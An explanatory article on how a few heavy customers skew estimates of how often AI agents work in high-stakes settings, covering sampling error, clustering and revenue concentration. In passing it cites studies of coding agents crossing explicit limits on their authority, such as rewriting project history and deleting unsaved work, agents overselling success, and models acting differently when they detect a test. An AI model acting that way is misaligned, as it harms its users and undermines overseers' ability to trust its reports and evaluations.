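# How a few heavy users shape estimates of high-stakes AI agent use

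## What a frequency estimate of high-stakes agent use is

A frequency estimate of high-stakes agent use is a figure for how often AI agents work in situations where a harmful action could do serious damage. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. AI developers make these estimates from their own logs, and outside analysts make them from whatever logs users publish. In both kinds of logs, a small number of heavy users, companies and automated pipelines produce much of the activity, so a figure that seems to describe agent use in general can mostly reflect one large customer.

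### Turns, tool calls and sessions

A turn begins when a person or a program gives an agent an instruction. It ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Each action the agent takes during a turn is a tool call, and a turn often includes many of them. A session is the whole connected piece of work, from the first instruction to the end.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them. The logs cover almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls per session. But turns vary widely in length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, while by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.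 Some turns also involve no action. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in OpenAI's agent Codex called at least one tool, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT.

Because session lengths vary so much, a frequency estimate depends on whether it counts sessions or tool calls. If 90 sessions have 10 tool calls each and 10 sessions have 400 each, the long sessions make up 10% of the sessions but 82% of the tool calls (4,000 of 4,900). Anthropic sampled its API traffic by tool call because it cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, and it acknowledges that this overweights long runs. Below, the frequency p always means a share of sessions.

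### What makes a context high-stakes

A high-stakes context is a session in which the agent has enough permission and independence that a harmful action could do serious damage. This definition depends on how severe the damage could be, regardless of how likely it is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which proposes a similar category to policymakers, likewise says that a malfunction is not necessarily more likely in a high-stakes deployment, but that its consequences are probably worse. The sector alone does not determine whether a use is high-stakes. The *Playbook* compares two uses of AI in a military environment and counts only one as high-stakes.

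The stakes depend on how far the agent's permissions reach, how long it runs, whether a person reviews its actions and whether anyone could undo them. These factors have to be considered together. An agent that can delete a company's live database is less worrying if a person approves every command, and a long unattended run matters little if the agent can access only a scratch folder.

Users set most of these conditions themselves, and fairly casually. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that they grant permissions by rules of thumb such as scope, risk and familiarity, without fully assessing what the agent is about to do. Habit loosens the controls further: new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, Anthropic found, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more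 than 40%. (The experienced users also interrupted more often, so they hadn't simply stopped watching.)

An analyst who instead labels sessions by occupation will get a different number. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorted published agent tools by how consequential their associated occupations are. Most tools for taking action served medium-stakes occupations, though finance was the main exception. Within high-stakes occupations, the tools mostly did the less dangerous parts of the job. For example, medical tools processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

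Anthropic also published figures on review and reversibility from a sample of 998,481 API tool calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model assigned these labels and sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is best read as an upper limit.

The 0.8% figure is a share of tool calls, so it doesn't show how rare dangerous sessions are. In 10,000 sessions of 100 tool calls each, it would mean 8,000 irreversible calls. Those calls could be spread across 8,000 sessions (80% of the total) or concentrated in as few as 80 (0.8%).

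Actual damage of this kind seems rare, at least where developers are watching. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 11 of these episodes, the damage was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The method misses any damage the developer never mentioned to the agent.

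### Why the frequency is needed

Safety tests measure how often a model misbehaves in a constructed scenario, and the rate varies widely between scenarios. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios. In a scenario about an education assistant, 83.3% of runs failed, while none failed in one about a mental-health chatbot. If real use consisted of these two situations in equal parts, the same models would have an overall failure rate of about 42%, but if nine in ten sessions involved the mental-health chatbot, the rate would be about 8%.

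For high-stakes contexts the calculation is a multiplication:

expected incidents = N × p × m

The expected number of incidents is N × p × m, where N is the number of sessions, p is the share that are high-stakes, and m is the rate of misbehaviour within high-stakes sessions. With 10 million sessions a month, p = 0.5% and m = 2%, there are 50,000 high-stakes sessions and 1,000 expected incidents. With p = 0.1%, there are 200 expected incidents. If the estimate of p is wrong by a factor of five, the estimate of incidents is too, however carefully m was tested.

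Common misbehaviour can be counted directly in real use, without the multiplication. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* graded 8,600 real transcripts for behaviour such as overselling success. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) took real conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Its forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release, though one was off by a factor of 21.

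A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that some risks emerge only at the scale of deployment. High-stakes contexts are worth counting because of rare, severe failures, so analysts still need both the failure rate from tests and the frequency of high-stakes use.

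The test rate may also be wrong, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked a model to guess whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A better estimate of p would not correct any resulting error in m.

### The frequency as a weighted average

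Every session comes from some customer. Let w_i be customer i's traffic share, the part of all sessions that comes from it, and let p_i be the share of that customer's own sessions that are high-stakes. Then

p = Σ w_i p_i

where Σ means "add up over all customers". This is bookkeeping and involves no assumption about how customers behave. Consider a provider with three customers and 10,000 sessions a month:

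| Customer | Sessions | Traffic share w_i | High-stakes sessions | Own share p_i | Contribution w_i p_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 80% | 800 | 10% | 8.0% |
| B | 1,500 | 15% | 30 | 2% | 0.3% |
| C | 500 | 5% | 10 | 2% | 0.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 840 | | 8.4% |

Two of the three customers use agents in high-stakes contexts 2% of the time, but the overall frequency is 8.4% because customer A accounts for 8.0 of those 8.4 percentage points. A simple average of the three customers' own shares would be 4.7%, which describes the typical customer instead of the typical session.

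The formula also limits each customer's contribution to between zero and that customer's share of traffic. Someone who knew everything about B and C but nothing about A could only place p between 0.4% and 80.4%. Knowing everything about A and B but nothing about C would narrow the range to between 8.3% and 13.3%.

A frequency estimate gives no weight to customers missing from its data, however they use their agents. Williams and colleagues left ChatGPT Enterprise, API and Codex traffic out of their main sample, and they note that their main estimates therefore describe only the remaining ChatGPT use. Public datasets can instead give a single source a large weight. About 16% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from one code repository, which belongs to the company that makes the logging tool.

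### Sampling, variance and standard error

Labelling every session is usually too expensive, so an analyst labels a sample and reports the share of its sessions that are high-stakes. A second sample would give a slightly different share by chance. The standard error measures how much the share typically varies from sample to sample.

Score each session 1 if it is high-stakes and 0 if it isn't. The average score is then simply the share. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example the mean is 0.084, so a score of 1 lies 0.916 above it and occurs 8.4% of the time, while a score of 0 lies 0.084 below it and occurs 91.6% of the time. The variance of a single session's score is therefore

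0.084 × 0.916² + 0.916 × 0.084² = 0.084 × 0.916 ≈ 0.077

and in general p(1−p).

An average over n sessions varies less than a single score, because chance highs and lows partly cancel. When the sessions are independent their variances add, so the sum of n scores has variance n × p(1−p). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves

variance of the estimate = p(1−p)/n

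The standard error is the square root of this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for yes-or-no scores on model tests, along with the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. A sample of 1,000 sessions that gives an estimate of 8.4% has a standard error of 0.88 percentage points and an interval from 6.7% to 10.1%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many sessions.

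Estimating a small frequency precisely takes a large sample. If p is 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 sessions contains about ten high-stakes ones, and the standard error is 0.032 percentage points, nearly a third of p.

All of this assumes that sessions are independent, meaning that once p is known, knowing the label of one session doesn't help in guessing the label of another. Unlike coin tosses, sessions from the same customer often aren't independent.

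### Overlapping information and changing customers

Suppose customer A's 8,000 sessions come from ten automated scripts, each run 800 times, and one of the ten does high-stakes work. An analyst who has read one session from each script knows what share of A's sessions are high-stakes, and reading the other 7,990 would add nothing. For estimating how companies in general use agents, all 8,000 sessions count as one observation because they come from one company.

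A weaker version of this appears in real logs. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of a visible breakdown between developer and agent was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository had one, and 0.336 if it did not. This finding concerns misbehaviour rather than stakes, but the formula assumes that neighbouring sessions have no such link. The effect can be large in model testing, where Miller found standard errors up to three times the naive ones when several questions concerned the same text passage.

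The variance formula p(1−p)/n works when an analyst draws individual sessions at random from last month's complete log and uses them to describe only that log. It understates the error when the sample comes in batches from a few customers, or when the result is meant to apply to customers outside the log. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect.

A large customer can also change, which would be a problem even if every session were independent. Suppose A moves to another provider. B and C then make up 75% and 25% of the traffic, and p drops from 8.4% to 2%. A sample of a million sessions taken the month before, from a much larger log with the original mix, would have had a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. The estimate would have been accurate for that month but about four times too high for the next.

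Agent traffic changes quickly. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues. The Claude Code user base doubled between January and mid-February of that year. Over roughly the same weeks, its longest turns got somewhat shorter, which Anthropic thinks may partly reflect a larger and more varied population of sessions. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many misbehaviours varied more within a single model's life than between models. Shifting use may not fully explain this, because OpenAI was also adjusting the system's instructions during that time.

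## Who counts as one user

A weighted average over customers requires a list of customers, but a single session can be attributed to more than one. Suppose a developer at a bank uses a coding assistant, and the software company behind the assistant buys its model through Amazon's cloud. An analyst could count the developer, her account, the bank, the software company or Amazon's marketplace as the customer, and the choice changes both the traffic shares and the standard error.

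### From sessions to marketplaces

| Level | Sessions in one group | What someone usually decides there |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One connected piece of work | The task |
| Person | Everything one human starts | Whether to approve the agent's actions |
| Account | Everything under one login or API key | Often nothing, since it's mainly a billing record |
| Company | All accounts of one organisation | Which systems agents may touch and who reviews them |
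| Reseller | All users of a product that runs on another firm's model | The system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and default permissions |
| Cloud marketplace | All companies that buy the model through one cloud provider | Billing and data storage |

The levels do not always nest neatly. One person may have two accounts, a team may share one account, and a company may buy both directly and through a marketplace.

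The University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab*, a public collection of coding-agent logs, divides each session into requests, which match the turns described earlier, and each request into agent steps. An agent step is one call to the model. A user's instruction starts the first step, and tool results start later ones.

The standard error can depend heavily on whether sessions are grouped by person or by employer. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each. Grouping these sessions by person would barely change the standard error unless a few people supplied many of them. Grouping them by employer could change it much more if thousands of those people work for the same few companies.

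### The level at which someone decides

The right level for counting users is the one at which someone decides permissions and workflows, because sessions resemble each other when a single decision set the agent's permissions and oversight for all of them. The intracluster correlation measures this resemblance. As a practical test, a cluster is all the sessions that would change if one decision-maker changed their mind.

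Take 20 companies with 50 accounts each and 10 sessions per account, or 10,000 sessions in total. Each company decides, for all its accounts, whether agents may alter live systems without review. Four allow it, and all their sessions are high-stakes. The other 16 forbid it, and none of theirs are. The frequency p is 20%. If an analyst wants to know how companies of this type use agents in general, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), and everything depends on what n counts:

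| Unit | n | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1.3 percentage points |
| Companies | 20 | 8.9 percentage points |

The log contains only 20 independent decisions, so the correct error is 8.9. Grouping by account still understates it by a factor of seven.

Too coarse a level creates a different problem, because it leaves too few groups to estimate the standard error reliably. Suppose the same companies buy through four marketplaces, five companies to each, and the marketplaces have no influence on permissions. The analyst now has only four shares to compare. If each marketplace serves one of the four permissive companies, every share is 20% and the estimated standard error is zero. If one marketplace serves all four, the shares are 80%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and the estimated standard error is 20 points. Over many repetitions the estimated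 variances would average to the correct value, but a single estimate could be far too low or too high. Analysts usually allow for this by widening the 95% interval, which extends about 3.2 standard errors either side with four groups, compared with 2.1 with twenty.

Counting users at a coarse level also overstates how much a single customer can affect p. A marketplace with 25% of the traffic could in principle contribute 25 percentage points to p, but only if all the unrelated companies on it used agents in high-stakes ways at once.

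### Products that resell a model

A coding product that runs on another firm's model is one API customer, but it serves many developers. They choose their own tasks, and many can change their settings, but they all start from the same system prompt and default permissions. One developer's choices affect only her own sessions, but if the product's maker turns off manual approval by default, that changes the sessions of everyone who kept the default, all on the same day.

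Claude Code isn't a reseller, but it has both layers. By default, users must approve each action. Anthropic thinks the growth of automatic approval among experienced users partly reflects people adjusting the product to their own preferences. The lower rate among new users fits a default that most of them leave alone at first. (They may also simply prefer to approve things.)

A new default can raise a product's share of high-stakes sessions even if no developer makes a new decision. Suppose 30% of a product's sessions involve live systems and a fifth of those run without approval, so 6% of all its sessions are high-stakes. If a new default raises the unapproved share from a fifth to four-fifths, 24% of all sessions become high-stakes.

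The analyst should normally treat a reseller as one cluster when calculating the standard error. That cluster contains all of each developer's sessions, so it also accounts for any similarity among one developer's sessions. The exception is a reseller that only passes on access to the model, with no system prompt or permissions of its own. Its customers make the decisions, so each customer should be its own cluster.

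### One person with many agents

Someone who starts 40 agents on the same code with the same permissions has made one decision about permissions. Treating the 40 sessions as independent would count that decision 40 times, so the person is the right cluster here.

Agents that start other agents raise a separate problem, because the way they are counted can change p, the share of sessions that are high-stakes. Suppose 99 people each run one ordinary session, and one person runs an agent that starts 40 subagents to work on a live database. If the subagents count as part of the session that started them, 1 session in 100 is high-stakes. If the log records each subagent as its own session, 41 in 140 are, or 29%. All 40 subagents work on the same first instruction, so 1% is the consistent answer. An analyst who compares two products has to check that both logs record subagents the same way.

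This matters more than it did a year or two ago. Anthropic noted in February 2026 that many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 worked in a single conversation, while multi-agent systems now run for hours.

### One actor behind thousands of accounts

An account can also be much too small a unit. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes distillation campaigns to three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against Anthropic's terms, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Counting each account as a user gives 24,000 users with roughly 700 exchanges each, but only three decision-makers were behind them, and MiniMax alone accounts for more than 13 million of the exchanges, or about 80%.

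When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An analyst who grouped the traffic by account would have seen many apparently independent users make the same switch on the same day, which is strong evidence of a single decision.

Finding these clusters took evidence that an ordinary usage study may not collect. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made the connection harder to spot. Anthropic traced them through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic made these attributions itself, though in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Any undetected campaigns would still appear in the data as thousands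 of small customers.

Merging all linked accounts doesn't fully solve the problem either. The companies got access through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. An analyst who treated the network as one user would therefore count those customers together with the distillers.

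Distillation could also distort the labels. The campaigns targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, so their traffic probably resembles real agent work. But a prompt written to collect training data may not be connected to a live system. Anthropic had a similar problem with its API sample. It suspected that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests, and it could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered ever took place. If a labelling model classifies such exchanges as real agent work, one hidden actor can raise the estimate of p with sessions in which nothing could go wrong.

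Anthropic estimated in the filing for its planned share sale that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who used its models in violation of its policies or terms, according to Fried's *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Total revenue for that period was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so the range is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate includes only the customers that Anthropic identified. Some outside experts believe that much of this is distillation, but the estimate covers other violations too.

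The number of actors behind that revenue matters more for p than the total does. If revenue tracked sessions exactly and one actor were behind all of it, that actor could contribute up to 7 percentage points to p. Thousands of unconnected customers would each matter as little as any other small customer. The published range is compatible with both cases.

### What providers cannot see

On the API, even sessions are hard to identify. One turn can involve dozens of requests, because the agent sends tool results back to the model in new requests. Anthropic can reliably group these into sessions only in its own products, such as Claude Code. Anthropic's labelling model read each tool call with the system prompt and the conversation up to that point, so the agent's later actions could not affect the label.

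The missing links harm the estimate of p more than its standard error. Anthropic can still tell its API customers apart, and each customer's cluster contains all of that customer's sessions, even if no one can separate them. An analyst could therefore group tool calls by customer and calculate a sound standard error for a share of tool calls. But p is a share of sessions, and grouping by customer can't recover it.

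To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic omitted tasks that only a few customers perform from its published map of agent tasks. This would also hide a high-stakes workflow that one very large company runs all day.

Marketplaces are a bigger gap. Fried reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The companies that buy through these marketplaces mostly set their own permissions, so the marketplaces should not be counted as three giant users. There are many such companies. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought more than $10 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

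Anthropic generally knows who these companies are. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic contracts with marketplace customers directly and pays the cloud provider a fee. But it has often lacked the content of their sessions. Until mid-2026, prompts and outputs on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, stayed within Amazon's systems and model providers never saw them, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic therefore could not label these customers' sessions, although it could count their spending.

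The rule changed with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bedrock customers who want these models must let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which keeps them for at least 30 days. Anthropic applies the same minimum on Google's and Microsoft's platforms. But according to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, turning on sharing does not share a customer's data from every model. Anthropic may therefore be unable to see a company's sessions until the company upgrades from an older model. The company would then look like a new customer in the logs, even though it may have been doing the same work for a year. Anthropic has also promised an arrangement that would keep the 30-day record on customers' own servers, which could again limit what Anthropic sees.

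Outside analysts usually have only revenue figures, and the accounting can hide how much customers spend through a cloud marketplace. When a customer spends a dollar on a model through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider for sales through Microsoft's cloud and counts only its own cut of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Suppose a developer that follows OpenAI's method reports $80 million from direct sales and $20 million from its 20% cut of sales through a cloud partner. The partner's customers spent $100 million, or 56% of the $180 million total, but the partner accounts for only 20% of the developer's reported revenue.

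## How concentrated agentic use is

When agent sessions are grouped by the customer who sets their permissions, the groups differ greatly in size, and this inequality determines how far one customer can move an estimate. AI developers don't seem to publish counts of agent sessions by customer, but there is public evidence on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), hours of agent runtime, and money. All three have heavy tails, meaning that the largest few values make up a large part of the total.

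### Measuring concentration

Suppose a provider has ten customers and 1,000 sessions a month. The largest customer runs 500 sessions and the second largest runs 200. The next three run 100, 50 and 50, and the last five run 20 each.

The simplest measure of concentration is the top k customers' share of use. Here the largest customer has 50% of the sessions and the largest two have 70%. Companies usually publish this kind of figure, but it doesn't show how traffic is split within the top group. Five customers with 25% of the traffic could have 5% each, or one could have 21% and the others 1% each.

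The Herfindahl index H uses the whole list. It is the sum of the squared traffic shares:

H = Σ w_i² = 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 2 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.02² = 0.307

If the ten customers were equal, H would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. For N equal customers, H is 1/N, so 1/H can be read as a number of equal-sized customers. Here 1/H is 3.3, so these ten customers are about as concentrated as three equal ones. The largest customer contributes 0.25 to the total of 0.307, while the seven smallest together add only 0.007. An analyst who knows only the top few shares can therefore often put a useful limit on H.

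The Pareto exponent α describes the shape of a whole distribution with one number. In a Pareto distribution, each doubling of size divides the number of customers above that size by 2^α. When α is small the number falls slowly, and very large customers are fairly common. The top fraction q of customers then holds this share of the total:

share of the top fraction q = q^(1−1/α)

The formula comes from ranking customers from largest to smallest. In a Pareto distribution, a customer's size is proportional to u^(−1/α), where u is the fraction of customers at or above that rank. Integrating this from 0 to q gives q^(1−1/α)/(1−1/α) for the top fraction q of customers, and 1/(1−1/α) for all customers, where q is 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the top fraction's share of the total, q^(1−1/α). The formula requires α above 1, because otherwise the total is infinite.

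Solving the formula for α lets an analyst calculate it from a published share S:

α = 1 / (1 − ln S / ln q)

The rule that 20% of customers bring 80% of the business corresponds to α = 1.16. In the ten-customer example, the top 10% hold 50%, which gives α = 1.43, but the top 20% hold 70%, which gives α = 1.28. A true Pareto distribution would give the same α both times. An α calculated from a single published share therefore doesn't show whether the distribution has a Pareto shape.

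### Tokens and runtime

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of OpenAI users: people on personal plans, people on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. For each group, they measured how many active users had used the agent Codex and what share of the group's output tokens (the text the models wrote) came from it. Active users were those who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to June 11, 2026.

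Fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens. Among organisational users, 17.3% used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the group's output tokens. Individual Codex users therefore got, on average, at least 20 times as many output tokens from Codex as the average individual user got from ChatGPT. For organisational users, the ratio was about ten.

Averaging over people hides how concentrated agentic use is. The average engineer on a business plan got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' output tokens combined. This can happen when a few people generate most of the tokens. If three engineers each generate 10,000 tokens using only ChatGPT and a fourth generates 270,000 using only Codex, the average Codex share is 25%, but Codex produces 90% of the tokens. Among legal staff, Codex's share was 1.9%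 for the average user and 17.6% for the group. A frequency estimate based on traffic resembles these group shares more than the per-person averages.

These comparisons are between two products, so they don't show how concentrated agent use is among Codex users. The study's runtime figures give a better indication. For the median OpenAI employee, Codex turns ran for 2.5 hours on June 11. At the 99th percentile, they ran for about 71 hours in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. The total can exceed 24 hours because overlapping turns are counted separately. If runtime followed a Pareto distribution, the 28-fold gap between the median and the 99th percentile would imply an α of about 1.17.

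OpenAI's staff are an unusual group, with no limit on how much they use the tools. Runtimes outside the company were much lower, but daily runtime at the 99th percentile rose by about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individual users during the study. Inside OpenAI, runtime since April rose by the most hours at the top of the distribution but by a larger percentage at the lower percentiles, so the relative gap was narrowing.

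The runtime measure also leaves out turns run from a batch script. It would not include a company that starts 10,000 Codex runs from a script every night, even though such a company might be the most concentrated source of agentic use.

Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, has published a more direct measure of concentration. Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption* reports that the top 10% of Cursor's users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. If "nearly two-thirds" means 66%, the average user in the top tenth consumed about 17 times as much as the average user in the rest. This figure measures concentration among the users of one product, who together count as a single customer to a developer whose model Cursor resells.

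### Revenue

Anthropic's share-sale filing gives the best public figures on large customers. The company's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Fried reported, and no single customer accounted for more than 10%, according to Sacra.

These two facts limit H, if we use revenue shares in place of traffic shares. If the five customers split the 25% equally, their squared shares add up to 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, and any unequal split adds up to more. H is therefore at least 0.0125, and 1/H is at most 80. The fifth-largest customer can't have more than 5%, so neither can any smaller one. The most concentrated arrangement is then 20 customers with 5% each, which makes 1/H equal to 20. That would leave no revenue for anyone else, and Anthropic has hundreds of other large customers, so 1/H is probably nearer to 80. Even 80 is tiny for a company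 with about 40 million customers.

The largest customers had a larger share a year earlier. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two customers each brought in 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Those two alone make H at least 0.029, so 1/H was at most 35. Anthropic's prospectus does not name them, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that resell models to many developers.

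A broader measure moved in the opposite direction. The data firm YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers accounted for 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year before, according to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*. The top 1% can gain share while the two largest customers lose it, if many other big customers grow quickly. But YipitData's figures are hard to reconcile with the filing. If two customers accounted for 24% of revenue in 2025, a 25% share for the whole top 1% leaves almost nothing for the others in that group. YipitData's list of customers probably differs from Anthropic's own.

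Spending is much more concentrated among Anthropic's customers. Sacra reports that the roughly 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 brought in 74% of the revenue. They are about 0.03% of the 40 million customers. They spent an average of $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for everyone else. Most of the 40 million are presumably individuals, so the concentration partly reflects the difference between what individuals and companies spend.

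Ramp, a US corporate card and bill payment company, measures concentration among businesses only. Its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Kharazian also called this a level of concentration risk "unseen in any other software category we track", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*.

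Ramp's data consists of anonymised payments by its own customers. Ramp (2026) put their number at more than 70,000 US businesses in June, and by November it was more than 85,000, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The top 1% is therefore at most about 850 companies, and fewer if the percentage refers only to businesses that pay for AI. There are several reasons to treat the 80% as a rough figure for the whole market:

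- Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology, as SemiAnalysis points out. The median Ramp customer spent $136 per employee a year on AI, while the median Fortune 500 company spent well under $100.
- Ramp's records probably don't show purchases through cloud marketplaces, the source of nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, as AI spending.
- A few hundred companies make a noisy sample. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warned that its spending estimate for the top 1% is more volatile than its others. It had just revised the July figure from about $7,400 per employee to $8,000, and it put August 9.7% below that.

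AI spending per employee varies widely between companies, but it doesn't measure how concentrated total use is. In October 2026, the median company in Ramp's top 1% spent $10,200 per employee a month, compared with $801 in the top 10% and $16.32 for the median company overall. These amounts include rented computing hardware as well as subscriptions and tokens, according to TechInformed. A company can spend a lot per employee without being a large customer. A startup with 20 staff at $10,200 each would spend $204,000 a month, while a bank with 100,000 staff at $16.32 each would spend $1.6 million, eight times as much.

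A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) found the same skew without using Ramp's data. Firms expected to spend an average of $3,108 per employee on AI in 2026, although more than half expected to spend $200 or less. A few firms raised the average so much that the bank capped its data at the 99th percentile before publishing averages.

### What a Pareto curve would imply

Each of the published shares gives a value of α, if one assumes that customer sizes follow a Pareto distribution:

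| Source | What it measures | Top group | Its share | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollick | Tokens, by Cursor user | 10% | about 66% | 1.22 |
| Kharazian | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by US business | 1% | 80% | 1.05 |
| 许 | Anthropic revenue in August 2026, by customer | 1% | 46% | 1.20 |
| Sacra | Anthropic revenue over a year, by customer | 0.03% | 74% | 1.04 |
| Johnston and colleagues | Output tokens, by organisational user | 17.3% | at least 63.3% | at most 1.35 |

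The last row is a lower limit because the study reports what Codex users generated on Codex, and the heaviest 17.3% of all users must have generated at least that much.

Even the small drop from 1.22 to 1.05 would raise the top 1% of customers' share of the total from 44% to 80%.

All these values are below 2, and a Pareto distribution has infinite variance when α is 2 or less. The variance depends on the average squared size. The customer at rank u has a size proportional to u^(−1/α), so the squared size is proportional to u^(−2/α), and the sum of these from the top down is finite only if 2/α is less than 1. Any actual list of customers has a finite variance, but that variance never stabilizes as the list grows, because eventually a new customer is large enough to dominate all the earlier ones.

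This limits how much an analyst gains from a longer list. With N customers of moderate and similar size, 1/H grows in proportion to N, so 100 times as many customers make the traffic 100 times less concentrated. When α is between 1 and 2, the sum of the squared sizes grows roughly like N^(2/α), while the square of the total grows like N². 1/H is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squares, so it grows roughly like N^(2−2/α). A hundredfold increase in customers then multiplies 1/H by only about 5 if α = 1.22, and by about 1.6 if α = 1.05.

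Anthropic's filing allows a partial check of the Pareto fit, because it gives the number of customers above several sizes. There are about 11,900 above $100,000 a year, nearly 2,000 above $1 million and about 250 above $10 million. Under a Pareto distribution, each tenfold rise in size would divide the count by the same factor, 10^α. The actual factors are about 6 and 8, which correspond to α = 0.77 and α = 0.90. PYMNTS reports that more than 9,000 organisations have each processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API and nearly 200 have processed over a trillion. The count falls 45-fold while the size rises 100-fold, which gives a similar α of about 0.83. An α this low implies that use is concentrated, although PYMNTS cites the figures as a sign that it is widely spread.

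So a single Pareto curve doesn't describe all of Anthropic's customers. Among the large ones, the tail is heavier than any α in the table implies. The method behind the table could not have produced such a tail, because it always gives an α above 1 when the top share is below 100%. The table's values only illustrate how concentrated use might be, so an analyst shouldn't put them into a standard-error formula. An actual list of traffic shares gives H directly, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

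### From tokens and revenue to sessions

There is a serious objection to using any of these numbers for a frequency estimate. The frequency p is a share of sessions, and tokens, runtime and revenue are not sessions. If heavy users mainly run longer sessions, their share of tokens overstates their share of sessions. Take the Cursor figure, where the top 10% of users have 66% of the tokens:

| Tokens per session, top 10% compared with the rest | Top 10%'s share of sessions |
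|---|---|
| Half as many | 80% |
| The same | 66% |
| Five times as many | 28% |
| About 17 times as many | 10% |

The first row could describe someone who runs thousands of short scripted jobs. The last row shows what it would take for the concentration to disappear entirely. That seems unlikely for Cursor, because its heaviest users often run several agents at once, which suggests they start more sessions as well as longer ones. But the range between the two rows is wide. Hollick also found that the median number of tokens per conversation varies a lot with the programming language, so two people with the same number of conversations can have quite different token totals.

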